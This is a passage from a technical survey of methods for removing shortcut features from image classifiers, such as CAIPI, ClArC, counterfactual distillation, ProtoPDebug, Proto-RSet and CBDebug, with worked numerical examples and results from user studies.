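Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, corrects the model by adding training images and leaves the loss function unchanged. When the user marks part of an image as irrelevant, CAIPI makes c copies of the image, changes that part in each copy, and keeps the correct label. If the user marks several parts, it makes c copies for each. It then refits the whole model with these counterexamples included, which works for any kind of classifier because it requires no access to gradients or internal layers.

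For a simple linear classifier, Teso and Kersting show why this discourages use of the marked part. Let the score be w · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) lists the image's features, w holds their weights and b is a constant. Take two copies, x̄₁ and x̄₂, that differ only in the marked part. If both lie exactly on the margin, the minimum distance from the decision boundary that the classifier tries to maintain, their scores must be equal:

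w · (φ(x̄₁) − φ(x̄₂)) = 0

The weights are then orthogonal to the difference between the copies, so that difference has no effect on the score. More varied copies make the score insensitive to more such differences.

The main setting is c, the number of randomised copies made of each training image. Teso and Kersting tested the method on pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner whose shade encoded the label. One copy of each image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and additional copies raised it further. In this test, a program supplied a correct mark for every image. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when the marks come from people, who may be mistaken.

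The choice of replacement content also matters. Teso and Kersting allow random values, a specified alternative, or the same part of another image from the same class. The last option is less reliable for the clothing pictures, where the square sits in a random corner, because the other image may have its square in the same corner and the copy would then have the same telltale shade. Random values work there because the squares appear in all classes. In the skin archive, the patches appear only in benign pictures. If noise replaced them, it would also appear only in benign pictures, and the network could learn the blocks of noise instead. Painting skin over the patches, as Nauta and colleagues did in their tests, would be safer.

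Counterexamples also do little if the model is poorly suited to the intended rule. Teso and Kersting tried two versions of a linear classifier on the tiny coloured images. The corrections barely affected the version that tended to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly moved the version that favoured a few features toward the intended rule.

An image generator can create new pictures instead of altered copies. Chai, Qi and colleagues, in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, showed crowd workers attribution maps and asked them to name one concept that had misled the classifier and one it should have used. In their example, the classifier mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the concept it should have used was a camera. The researchers then used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of art studios containing cameras, and retrained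 the classifier on them.

Adding 2,000 of these pictures indiscriminately lowered accuracy on 12 types of indoor scene from 86.75% to 85.25%. When Chai and colleagues instead added 1,500 pictures whose classification was uncertain and that looked unlike the misleading concept, accuracy rose to 89.92%. But if the added pictures of art studios all contain cameras, the classifier could learn to use cameras as a new shortcut, even though a camera doesn't make a room an art studio.

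### Editing a direction inside the network

A band-aid covers particular pixels, but it also changes the network's activations, the numbers its units compute for an image x. At a chosen layer l, these form a vector a(x). If images with and without band-aids differ mainly along one direction in this space, the developer can correct that direction without a mask. The expert only has to identify which images contain the shortcut, and can label whole SpRAy clusters at once. A direction can also represent a colour cast or a change in brightness, which a mask cannot isolate.

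*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced this approach as Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The developer trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the shortcut from those without it. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v here. The developer can use v in three ways.

**Projective ClArC (P-ClArC)** removes the shortcut when the network makes a prediction. It replaces each activation vector a with

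a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

where z is the average activation vector of images without the shortcut. The number v · a measures how strongly the image expresses the shortcut. If it is 5 for a picture with a band-aid and the average for clean pictures is 1, the formula subtracts 4v. The developer inserts this calculation as an extra layer after layer l and may not need to retrain anything.

The formula assumes everything else the network uses lies at right angles to v. If the direction also carries information about the lesion, the projection removes that too. The projection also applies to every class, even though a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another. Delzer and Bender note that the choice of layer is crucial for this reason, and that finding a suitable one may take many trials. Deeper layers often separate concepts better, but some shortcuts are clearer in earlier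 ones.

**Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC)** adds the shortcut during further training. The formula is the same, except that z is now the average for images with the shortcut. The program applies it to a random share of the training images from all classes, so that a band-aid no longer indicates any particular class. The developer then retrains the layers after l. The settings to tune are l and the poison rate, which is the share of images that receive the shortcut.

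This correction is indirect because it encourages the use of other evidence but does not penalise attention to the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues found that A-ClArC often made predictions more robust to an inserted artifact but barely lowered the relevance that LRP assigned to the artifact. They suggest that this may be because the correction is indirect.

**Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC)**, which Dreyer and colleagues developed, applies the idea behind RRR to activations instead of pixels. It penalises the network's sensitivity to the shortcut direction:

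L = classification loss + λ (∇ₐ[m · F(a(x))] · v)²

F(a) is the list of class scores that the layers after l compute from the activations, m contains one weight per class, and ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations. The expression inside the outer brackets, which training pushes toward zero, measures how much the weighted scores would change if the image showed slightly more of the shortcut.

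The vector m lets the developer correct only some classes. Setting its entry to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest leaves the other classes free to use the feature. For correcting all classes, Dreyer and colleagues found that drawing each entry at random from −1 and 1 for every image worked better than setting every entry to 1. A plausible reason is that when all entries are 1, opposite effects on two classes could cancel out and go unpenalized. The developer also has to tune λ, which trades accuracy against insensitivity to the shortcut.

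In A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the layers up to and including l must stay frozen. If they changed, the network might represent the shortcut along a different direction, and v would no longer point to it. The same applies if the developer fine-tunes a network after adding a P-ClArC layer.

### Finding the right direction

All three variants fail if v is wrong, and the usual way of computing it is unreliable. The direction that best separates two groups of points need not be the direction that leads from one group to the other, because a linear classifier also adjusts its weights to cancel out noise. Dreyer and colleagues recommend an alternative based on how the activations vary with the shortcut labels:

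v ∝ Σₓ (a(x) − ā)(t(x) − t̄)

where t(x) is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 otherwise, and ā and t̄ are averages over the labelled images. The symbol ∝ means that only the direction matters.

They tested both approaches by adding a known artifact to images and measuring how the activations changed. A perfect v would point in the direction of the average change, giving a cosine similarity of 100%. On one network and three datasets, their version scored over 90%, while the linear classifiers scored below 60%. Attribution maps did not reveal the difference, because maps made with the faulty directions often highlighted the artifact just as well. A developer who can insert the shortcut into clean images should therefore run this test before correcting the model.

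The choice of images also affects v. In the skin archive, comparing patched images with all the others would mix up the patch with the difference between benign and malignant lesions. Delzer and Bender advise computing v within a single class, for example from benign lesions with and without patches. This requires a class that contains both kinds of image. If every benign image had a patch and no malignant image did, the developer could not separate the two directions this way.

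### Judging generated changes

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works even in that extreme case, and the expert doesn't have to identify the shortcut beforehand. In the version that Bender and colleagues describe, a round goes as follows:

1. For each training image x with label y, the program chooses a different target label.
2. From x and the target label, an image generator makes the counterfactual image x̃.
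3. The expert compares x with x̃ and decides whether the core feature has changed. If it has, x̃ is a true counterfactual. If only something irrelevant has changed, it is a false counterfactual.
4. The program adds each false counterfactual to the training set under its original label y.
5. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set and repeats the process if necessary.

In Delzer and Bender's example, which uses the watermarked faces, a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile. The generator makes the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder, and the classifier's prediction changes to "smiling". The mouth hasn't changed, so the expert rejects the new label. The training set gains an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination it lacked.

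True counterfactuals, in which the generator changes the mouth as well as the prediction, would not help in the same way because they tend to belong to a combination that is already common. Delzer and Bender discard them because adding them would make the imbalance worse. Bender and colleagues write that they add true counterfactuals under the target label, but their algorithm leaves them out.

The expert judges each pair yes or no and needs no knowledge of machine learning. The developer can fine-tune the existing classifier or train a new one, so the correction can change more than the last few layers. The most important choice is the generator, which must change the prediction by making a visible, realistic change to the image, because faint noise that means nothing to a person can also change a neural network's prediction.

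To deal with this, the generator that both teams use, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), follows the gradients of a smoother imitation of the classifier and passes its changes through a diffusion model, an image generator that builds pictures by removing noise. SCE is also designed to change one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals of one image, it blocks the changes it has already used, which can reveal more shortcuts.

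The number of possible label changes grows quickly with the number of classes. Two classes allow only two changes, one in each direction, but ten classes allow 90. Producing and judging counterfactuals for all of them could become impractical. Deciding when to stop is also difficult, because validation images may contain the same shortcut.

### One decision for many images

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), that reduces both the computation and the number of judgements. DiDAE uses a frozen foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, to convert an image into a vector z. A dictionary supplies directions in this vector space, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property.

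To create a counterfactual, DiDAE moves z along one direction:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ

Here vₖ is direction k in the dictionary, cₖ is the image's current value along it, and c′ₖ is the new value. DiDAE sets c′ₖ to the highest or lowest value in a set of validation images, which keeps that property within a realistic range. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture. This edit takes a single calculation, while SCE searches for each counterfactual in many small steps. DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

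DiDAE also reduces the number of judgments an expert has to make. It first discards images that did not change the classifier's prediction or that look unrealistic. It then groups the rest by direction and shows the expert one collage of before-and-after pairs per group. The expert decides whether the direction represents a core feature or a shortcut, or whether the images are unusable. That decision applies to every image in the group and to every classifier that uses the same foundation model. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction for each classifier, the expert makes 10 decisions instead of 3,000.

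Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE ranked the directions by how often changing them altered the classifier's prediction. Graffiti, a known shortcut for freight cars, ranked near the top, as did a view down a receding railway track, which nobody had reported. One round of correction for the track direction raised the average accuracy across combinations of class and track from 96.4% to 97.2%. The first author acted as the expert, so the test does not show whether someone unfamiliar with the method would have made the same decisions.

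The collages were more informative than the directions' automatic names. One direction was named "bin", which sounds like a shortcut, but the collage showed that it changed the body of the railway car.

After the decisions, the developer fine-tunes the classifier on the false counterfactuals, as in CFKD. The foundation model needs no retraining, but the method requires a dictionary and a decoder suited to the images. Public versions exist for everyday photographs, while developers in a specialised field may have to train their own. DiDAE can only make changes that the dictionary's directions describe, so the choice of dictionary is important. A direction that mixes a shortcut with a core feature is especially risky, since one wrong decision would mislabel a whole group of training images and could carry over to several classifiers.

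## Correcting parts and concepts instead of pixels

DiDAE lets one decision cover many images, but it needs an image generator and a dictionary of directions. Correcting many images at once is easier with classifiers that base their predictions on parts or concepts a person can inspect. An expert can object once to a feature such as "branch" or "coloured patch", and the developer can then change how the classifier uses it in every image.

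### How a part-prototype network classifies

Most part-prototype networks build on a design from 2019 called ProtoPNet. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, divide its calculation into three stages:

1. A series of layers, usually pretrained, turns the image into a grid of vectors. In their version the grid is 7 by 7, and each vector holds 128 numbers that describe one rectangular region of the picture.
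2. The network compares each stored prototype, which is a vector of the same length, with every vector in the grid. It keeps the best match.
3. For each class, the network multiplies these best matches by a set of weights and adds up the results. It then converts the class scores to probabilities.

The match between a prototype p and a region's vector q is

act(p, q) = log(‖p − q‖² + 1) − log(‖p − q‖² + ε)

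where ‖p − q‖² is the squared distance between them and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when they are identical. A squared distance of 1 gives a match of 0.69, while a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, so close matches count for much more. The score of class y for image x is

score(y, x) = Σⱼ wⱼʸ aⱼ(x)

where aⱼ(x) is prototype j's best match anywhere in the image and wⱼʸ is its weight for that class.

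Suppose the class "crested auklet" has two prototypes, each with a weight of 1. One shows the bird's head, and the other shows a blue square that appears in all the training photographs of auklets. For a photograph with the square, the matches might be 2.0 and 4.6, for a score of 6.6. For an auklet without the square, they might be 2.0 and 0.2, for a score of 2.2. If another species scores 3.0 on the second photograph, the network misclassifies the auklet.

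Training tends to turn shortcuts like this into prototypes. One part of the loss is lower when each training image has a region close to some prototype of its class. Another part pushes the prototypes of other classes away from the regions in that image. A square that appears in every auklet picture and nowhere else satisfies both. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image of its class. This step, called projection, lets the expert see each prototype as a patch of a real photograph.

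### Why one verdict covers many images

An expert could also correct a part-prototype network with masks. An earlier method called IAIA-BL adds a penalty for each masked training image x of class y:

penalty(x) = Σ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ A(p, x)‖ + Σ ‖A(p′, x)‖

Here A(p, x) is a map of where prototype p matches image x, m is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for irrelevant ones, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first sum covers the prototypes p of class y and penalises matches outside the relevant area. The second covers the prototypes p′ of all other classes and penalises any match.

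Like the masks for RRR, m applies to a single photograph, so the expert may have to draw many masks before the network improves. But a prototype is a vector that the network compares with every image, so forbidding the blue square affects every picture that contains it, wherever it appears.

Some verdicts should apply only to certain classes. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is useful for recognising a winter scene but irrelevant to telling dogs from wolves. Their method lets the expert forbid a patch for one class or all classes.

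People can also give these verdicts quickly. In an online experiment, lay people took about six seconds per image to decide whether a highlighted patch covered part of a bird or only background, and they agreed 96% of the time. But telling a bird from its background is easy, and a dermatologist would probably need longer to decide whether a pattern inside a lesion matters. A verdict is also unreliable if the expert can't tell what the prototype represents.

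### ProtoPDebug and its two losses

Bontempelli and colleagues explain why deleting a bad prototype often fails to fix a classifier. If the developer continues training, another prototype can learn the same shortcut. If the developer keeps the other prototypes fixed and refits only their weights, none of those prototypes may be useful. In one of their networks, both prototypes of a class had learned the same coloured square. When they added a term that encouraged prototypes to differ, one learned the square and the other learned something neither recognisable nor useful. The square was enough to classify the training images, so training put little pressure on the network to learn anything better.

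Their method, ProtoPDebug, instead keeps a record of what the expert has rejected and uses it in further training:

1. For each prototype, the program retrieves the training images that match it best and highlights the matching regions. Bontempelli and colleagues used five images per prototype for birds and ten for chest X-rays.
2. The expert marks a region as a shortcut, marks it as especially good, or leaves it unmarked.
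3. The program cuts out each marked region and converts it to a vector. Shortcuts go into a set of forbidden patches, F, and good regions into a set of valid patches, V.
4. The developer fine-tunes the network with two additional losses, one for each set.
5. The process repeats until the expert finds no more shortcuts.

The complete loss is L + λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_remember, where L is the network's usual training loss and the two λs set the strength of the additions. For K classes, the new terms are

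L_forget = (1/K) Σ_y max act(p, f)

L_remember = −(1/K) Σ_y min act(p, v)

In both formulas, p ranges over the prototypes of class y, f over the forbidden patches for that class, and v over the valid ones.

For each class, the forgetting loss penalises the closest match between any prototype and any forbidden patch. Suppose a class has one forbidden patch and two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.01 and 1 from it. Their match scores are 4.6 and 0.69, so the class contributes 4.6 to the sum over classes, and training moves the first prototype away. Once its score falls below 0.69, the second prototype becomes the closest, and the loss pushes that one away too. If either moves back toward the patch in a later round, the loss rises again. ProtoPDebug therefore discourages relapse but can't rule it out, because relying on a strong enough shortcut may lower the usual loss by more than it raises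 the penalty.

The remembering loss rewards matches with valid patches and focuses on the weakest match. Taken literally, the formula pulls every prototype of a class toward every valid patch, so valid patches that look very different could pull a prototype in conflicting directions. Bontempelli and colleagues did not need this loss for birds and set λ_r to zero. It clearly helped on chest X-rays, where shortcuts were so common that the network had difficulty retaining anything else. The final F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.54 with the loss and 0.40 when they left it out of the last two rounds.

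### Three corrections against full pixel masks

Bontempelli and colleagues compared patches with masks on five species from CUB-200, a public collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They added a coloured square at a random position in every training image of three species, using a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares. ProtoPDebug received three corrections, one cut-out square for each affected species. Other networks received IAIA-BL masks for three images, 5% of the training images, 20% of them, or all of them.

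All the networks classified the training images almost perfectly. On the test images, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained on the same photographs without squares. A network trained with three masks did no better than an uncorrected one. Additional masks helped, but even a network given a mask for every training image performed worse than ProtoPDebug.

Poor tuning of the masks is unlikely to explain this result. The researchers tried four strengths for the mask penalty and kept the one that did best on the test images, which if anything favours the masks. But a planted square is easy for ProtoPDebug to handle. It looks the same in every picture, so one cut-out can represent every copy, whereas sky and foliage vary much more.

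The test also differed from real debugging in two ways. The researchers supplied all the corrections at the start instead of asking an expert to find the squares, and they switched off projection because it drew the prototypes toward the shortcuts. Without projection, a prototype may not exactly match any real patch, so the expert sees only the closest match. Even in this controlled setting, ProtoPDebug occasionally learned to use the water behind the birds, which the corrections had not forbidden. Finding these remaining shortcuts takes further rounds.

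### Proto-RSet and the ellipsoid of good models

With ProtoPDebug, the expert has to wait for the network to retrain after each set of verdicts. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by preparing many alternative models in advance. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform almost equally well on the same data, though they may rely on different evidence. The paper's method, Proto-RSet, responds to a verdict by choosing a different model from the set, which takes at most a few seconds.

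The set of all good networks is too complicated to calculate. Donnelly and colleagues therefore freeze the prototypes and the layers that produce the grid of vectors, so that only the weights in the last layer can vary. They also give each prototype a single weight, which connects it to its own class. A network with 200 classes and ten prototypes per class then has 2,000 adjustable weights instead of 400,000.

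With everything else fixed, the training loss L(w) is a bowl-shaped function of the weights w, with its lowest point at w*. Near that point,

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how steeply it rises in each direction. There is no first-derivative term because the slope is zero at the bottom of the bowl. If the developer accepts any loss up to a limit θ, the acceptable weights are those that satisfy

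(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − L(w*))

This region is an ellipsoid centred on w*, long in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss and short in directions where the loss rises quickly. In most of their tests, Donnelly and colleagues set θ at 10% above the lowest loss.

To remove prototype j, the program requires wⱼ = 0, which defines a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible weights. Every point where the hyperplane meets the ellipsoid is a model that doesn't use the prototype and stays within the limit. The intersection is another ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so the program can remove more prototypes in the same way.

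For example, suppose a class has two prototypes and the best weights are w* = (1, 1). Let H have 1s on its diagonal and 0.8s elsewhere, and let the right-hand side of the inequality be 0.5.

1. Setting w₁ to 0 and leaving w₂ at 1 makes the left-hand side equal 1. That exceeds 0.5, so simply deleting the first prototype would raise the loss too much.
2. Now let w₂ increase by d. The left-hand side becomes 1 − 1.6d + d², which is smallest at d = 0.8, where it equals 0.36.
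3. Since 0.36 is below 0.5, the program can remove the prototype by changing the weights to (0, 1.8). Any w₂ between about 1.43 and 2.17 would also be acceptable.

The value of 0.8 means that the two prototypes tend to match the same images, so one can replace the other. If it were 0, the left-hand side could never fall below 1. The hyperplane would then miss the ellipsoid, and Proto-RSet would warn the expert that removing the prototype would reduce accuracy too much. Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a real bird classifier and found that the weight on another roughly doubled, although the two looked fairly different.

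The expert can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. The models that satisfy this no longer form an ellipsoid, so the expert has to remove any unwanted prototypes before setting minimum weights. If the expert's demands leave no acceptable model, the program can add random patches from the training images as new prototypes and recalculate the set. The new prototypes also need checking, because some may focus on the wrong part of the image. When Donnelly and colleagues added 25 to a skin-lesion classifier, nine focused mainly on the background.

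### Lay users and planted squares

To test whether people without technical training could use Proto-RSet, Donnelly and colleagues added squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They chose a network that had clearly learned the squares, and judged by inspection that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes unmistakably represented them. They asked participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

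Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who had found no more than two of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. The remaining 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each. The researchers then applied each person's removals using four methods:

| Method | Computation (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points, mean ± standard deviation) |
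|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, even though the comparison counted every Proto-RSet update during the session and only one ProtoPDebug retraining per person. ProtoPDebug's results also varied much more, and some of its models became substantially less accurate. But retraining only the last layer was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet and took just over eight minutes. Its main weakness was that it only penalised the removed weights, so some of them could grow again, whereas Proto-RSet keeps them at zero.

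These times leave out the time people spend looking at pictures. An average session with Proto-RSet lasted 33.6 minutes, and most of that was the person's time. The study excluded two in five of the people who finished because they did not do the task well enough. The rest removed about three times as many prototypes as the researchers had considered clear cases, which suggests that they also removed some doubtful ones.

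The images used to measure accuracy contained no squares, so the accuracy scores don't show whether the squares still influenced the models. Donnelly and colleagues therefore examined the prototypes for one randomly chosen participant who had found all 27 clear cases. After correction with ProtoPDebug, 6.3% of the prototypes still sat mostly on planted squares, compared with 0.5% after Proto-RSet. The counts were closer, 21 prototypes against 7, because the ProtoPDebug model used far fewer prototypes overall.

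The participant had overlooked those seven prototypes and could still have removed them. With ProtoPDebug, retraining can move a prototype onto a square even after the expert has objected. However, this comparison rests on one person's judgements. It may also understate how well ProtoPDebug can perform, because Donnelly and colleagues' training schedule included projection, which Bontempelli and colleagues had switched off because it favoured shortcuts.

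### Concept bottlenecks and CBDebug

Part-prototype networks are a type of concept bottleneck model. In these models, an extractor φ scores an image x on each of a set of concepts, and a final layer h predicts the label from those scores, φ(x), alone. The final layer is typically a weighted sum with few nonzero weights.

The concepts can be image patches or words. Enouen and Galhotra tried their 2026 debugging method, CBDebug, on one model of each kind. PIP-Net learns patches from the training images, and Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score images for named concepts such as "harbour" or "hooked beak".

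The expert reviews the concepts and marks the unwanted ones. Six computer science students did this for models that classified birds or pets. On Waterbirds, the average agreement between students who reviewed the same model was 97.9% for patches but 51.4% for words. This may be because ten example patches show what a concept stands for, while words such as "path" or "large size" are more open to interpretation.

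After removing the marked concepts, CBDebug prepares new training data in three steps. The first, called "label", records how strongly each training image i expresses the unwanted concepts. If the student marked "beach" and "forest", the program stores a beach score and a forest score for each image, written vᵢ. This turns a few judgments about concepts into labels for the whole dataset, which would take someone a long time to produce by hand.

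The "reweight" step makes images count for more if they break the link between the unwanted concepts and the class. The program first pairs each vᵢ with the image's true class yᵢ. It then creates a second dataset by shuffling the classes, which destroys any link between concepts and classes. A separate classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart. If η(yᵢ, vᵢ) is its estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

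uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

A pair that is rare in the original data but common after shuffling receives a large weight.

The four groups of Waterbirds provide an example. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds, and 74% of all its images have a land background, so shuffling would pair about 825 waterbirds with land, compared with 56 in the original data. A classifier that knew the true background would ideally estimate η = 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, for a weight of 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug calculated from one student's verdicts:

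| Group | Training images | Expected number after shuffling | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug gave the right groups more weight, but less than the ideal amount, probably because its concept scores are an imperfect guide to the background. Its weights raise the share of land backgrounds in the waterbird class from 5% to about 39%. Bird type and background would be independent at 74%, so the correction weakens the shortcut, but the background still helps predict the class.

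Heavy reliance on a few dozen images can also make training unstable. The "augment" step deals with this by altering images that have low weights. The probability of altering image i is

pᵢ = ((u_max − uᵢ) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where u_max and u_min are the highest and lowest weights. The exponent γ, usually 2, makes the program less likely to alter images that are already useful. If every image had exactly its group's average weight, CBDebug would alter all the waterbirds on water, 85% of the landbirds on land, 42% of the landbirds on water and none of the waterbirds on land.

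For PIP-Net, the program pastes in patches that strongly match the unwanted concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of an unwanted concept, which makes up 25% of the result. For example, it might add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on a lake and keep the label. Like the altered copies in CAIPI, these pictures add combinations that the training data lacked. But since CBDebug picks the unwanted concepts at random, it may also add more water to a picture of a waterbird, which doesn't help break the correlation between the two. The developer then retrains the model on the altered images with the new weights.

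The same idea can work for a classifier that has no concept layer. In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), users see the correct and incorrect predictions for one class side by side and type a short phrase, such as "water background", to describe what the misclassified images have in common. CLIP measures how well each image fits the phrase, and the program uses these scores to reweight the training data. With feedback from 26 non-experts, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups by an average of 17.1%. However, the method depends on mistakes that users can see, so it would probably miss a shortcut like the coloured patches in the skin archive, which mostly led to correct predictions.

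### Changing the features or only their weights

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, point out that such a model can go wrong in its concepts or in how it combines them, and that these faults need different corrections. ProtoPDebug, Proto-RSet and CBDebug all start from verdicts on concepts, but they change different parts of the model:

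| Method | What the update can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | The prototypes and their weights | The pretrained layers, in the published tests |
| Proto-RSet | The weights | The prototypes and all earlier layers |
| CBDebug with PIP-Net | The whole network | Nothing |
| CBDebug with Post-hoc CBM | The weights | CLIP and the list of concepts |

Changing only the weights is fast and predictable. A prototype with a weight of zero cannot contribute to any prediction, but another prototype may carry some of the same information, for instance if it covers part of a wing along with the sea behind it. And if the network never learned a useful feature for a species, changing the weights cannot add one. Bontempelli and colleagues had this problem with two prototypes per class. Donnelly and colleagues had more features to choose from, since their network started with 14 prototypes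 per class and its training encouraged them to differ.

Retraining the whole network can produce missing features, but the network may also learn another shortcut. Enouen and Galhotra found that ordinary retraining could replace the background concepts that users had removed with new ones. CBDebug's weights and altered images are meant to make such concepts less useful during training. ProtoPDebug is more limited when the developer freezes the pretrained layers, because its prototypes can then move from a branch to a beak only if those layers already distinguish the two.

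Proto-RSet and CBDebug with Post-hoc CBM both adjust only the final weights, but they define a good model differently. Proto-RSet measures loss on the original training images, where the shortcut still predicts the label, so any shortcut the expert has missed helps a model qualify as good. Donnelly and colleagues recognised part of this problem and raised the loss limit in their user study to 20% above the lowest loss. CBDebug changes the training data first, so a model that relies on the marked concepts, even through another concept, no longer fits as well. It offers no comparable protection against shortcuts that nobody has marked.

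None of these methods works well on a prototype that mixes a core feature with a shortcut, such as one that matches a beak in some images and a twig in others. Users can remove the shortcut only by discarding the beak as well. *Personalized Interpretability*, by Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, lets users split a prototype like this into separate concepts. In tests that included a user study with photographs of birds, cars and pets, the concepts became more consistent without a loss of accuracy.

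Named concepts can hide the same kind of mixture, because an expert who approves "hooked beak" cannot see what in the image affects its score. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* presents models that link each concept to the image parts used as evidence for it. The expert can then check whether those parts match the concept's name and correct any that don't.

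## What changes from one round to the next

After a correction, the expert inspects a different model, which may now rely more on core features. But the training images still contain every shortcut the expert overlooked, and training still rewards the model for using them. The model may replace a removed shortcut with another one (substitution) or relearn a shortcut that an earlier round removed (relapse). Both can develop during the training that follows a correction, so the expert has to look again even when the correction seems to have worked.

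### A worked example of substitution

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has to separate two equally common classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. For each image, it receives a measurement x₁ of a core feature and measurements x₂ and x₃ of two shortcuts. Each measurement equals the label plus independent, normally distributed noise, with a variance of 1 for the core feature, 0.25 for the first shortcut and 0.5 for the second. So in training, both shortcuts are more reliable than the core feature.

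The classifier predicts y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is positive. The most accurate weights are inversely proportional to the variances:

w₁ = 1/1 = 1, w₂ = 1/0.25 = 4, w₃ = 1/0.5 = 2

For an image with y = 1, the score has a mean of 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 and a variance of 1² × 1 + 4² × 0.25 + 2² × 0.5 = 7. The prediction is correct if the score is positive, which has a probability of Φ(7/√7) = 99.6%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

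At a new hospital, both shortcuts might point to the opposite class. The mean score for y = 1 would then be 1 − 4 − 2 = −5, and accuracy would drop to Φ(−5/√7) = 2.9%. Two debugging rounds change this as follows:

1. The expert marks the first shortcut. The developer removes x₂ and refits the classifier, which leaves weights of 1 and 2. The second shortcut's share of the total weight rises from 2/7, or 29%, to 2/3, or 67%.
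2. The expert marks the second shortcut. The developer removes x₃, so only the core feature remains.

| Test images | No correction | First shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts as in training | 99.6% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Only the first shortcut reversed | 35.3% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Only the second shortcut reversed | 87.2% | 28.2% | 84.1% |
| Both shortcuts reversed | 2.9% | 28.2% | 84.1% |

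The first correction greatly improves accuracy on images where the first shortcut is misleading. But on images where only the second is misleading, accuracy falls from 87.2% to 28.2%. The second shortcut's weight is still 2, but the first shortcut no longer outweighs it.

The second shortcut's weight itself can also grow if the two shortcuts vary together, as band-aids and skin markers might if the same clinics used both. Suppose the noise in x₂ and x₃ has a covariance of 0.2. The best initial weights are then about 1, 3.5 and 0.6, so the second shortcut has only 11% of the total. When the developer removes the first shortcut, the second's weight rises to 2 and its share to 67%. An expert could easily miss it until the second round.

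Accuracy on images like the training data falls with each correction, from 99.6% to 95.8% and then 84.1%. A developer who checked only that number would reject both corrections. The remaining errors come from noise in the core feature, so removing more shortcuts cannot fix them. If better training halved the variance of that noise, accuracy would rise to 92.1%.

### Birds, chains and the sea

Real networks also replace one shortcut with another. Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on bird species with misleading backgrounds. To find these species, they trained one network on whole photographs and another on birds without their backgrounds, then tested both on birds pasted onto other species' backgrounds. They kept the 20 species on which the two networks' performance differed most, repeated the comparison among those, and collected corrections for the worst five.

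In each round, ten new participants sorted the prototypes' matching patches into bird and background. The program recorded a patch as a shortcut if at least 80% of them chose background. Before any correction, the network had learned to use branches to recognize two of the species and the sky to recognize a third. After the first correction, it mostly avoided these shortcuts but used the sea to recognize another species. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues found that the network had switched from tree branches to a chain, which also correlated with the species and which nobody had forbidden.

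Background patches fell from 19 of 97 in the first round to 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. The table compares the original network with the final one. "Activation on the bird" is the share of the prototypes' strongest response that falls on the bird, averaged over the two prototypes for each species.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation on the bird before | Activation on the bird after |
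|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 60.5% | 94.5% |
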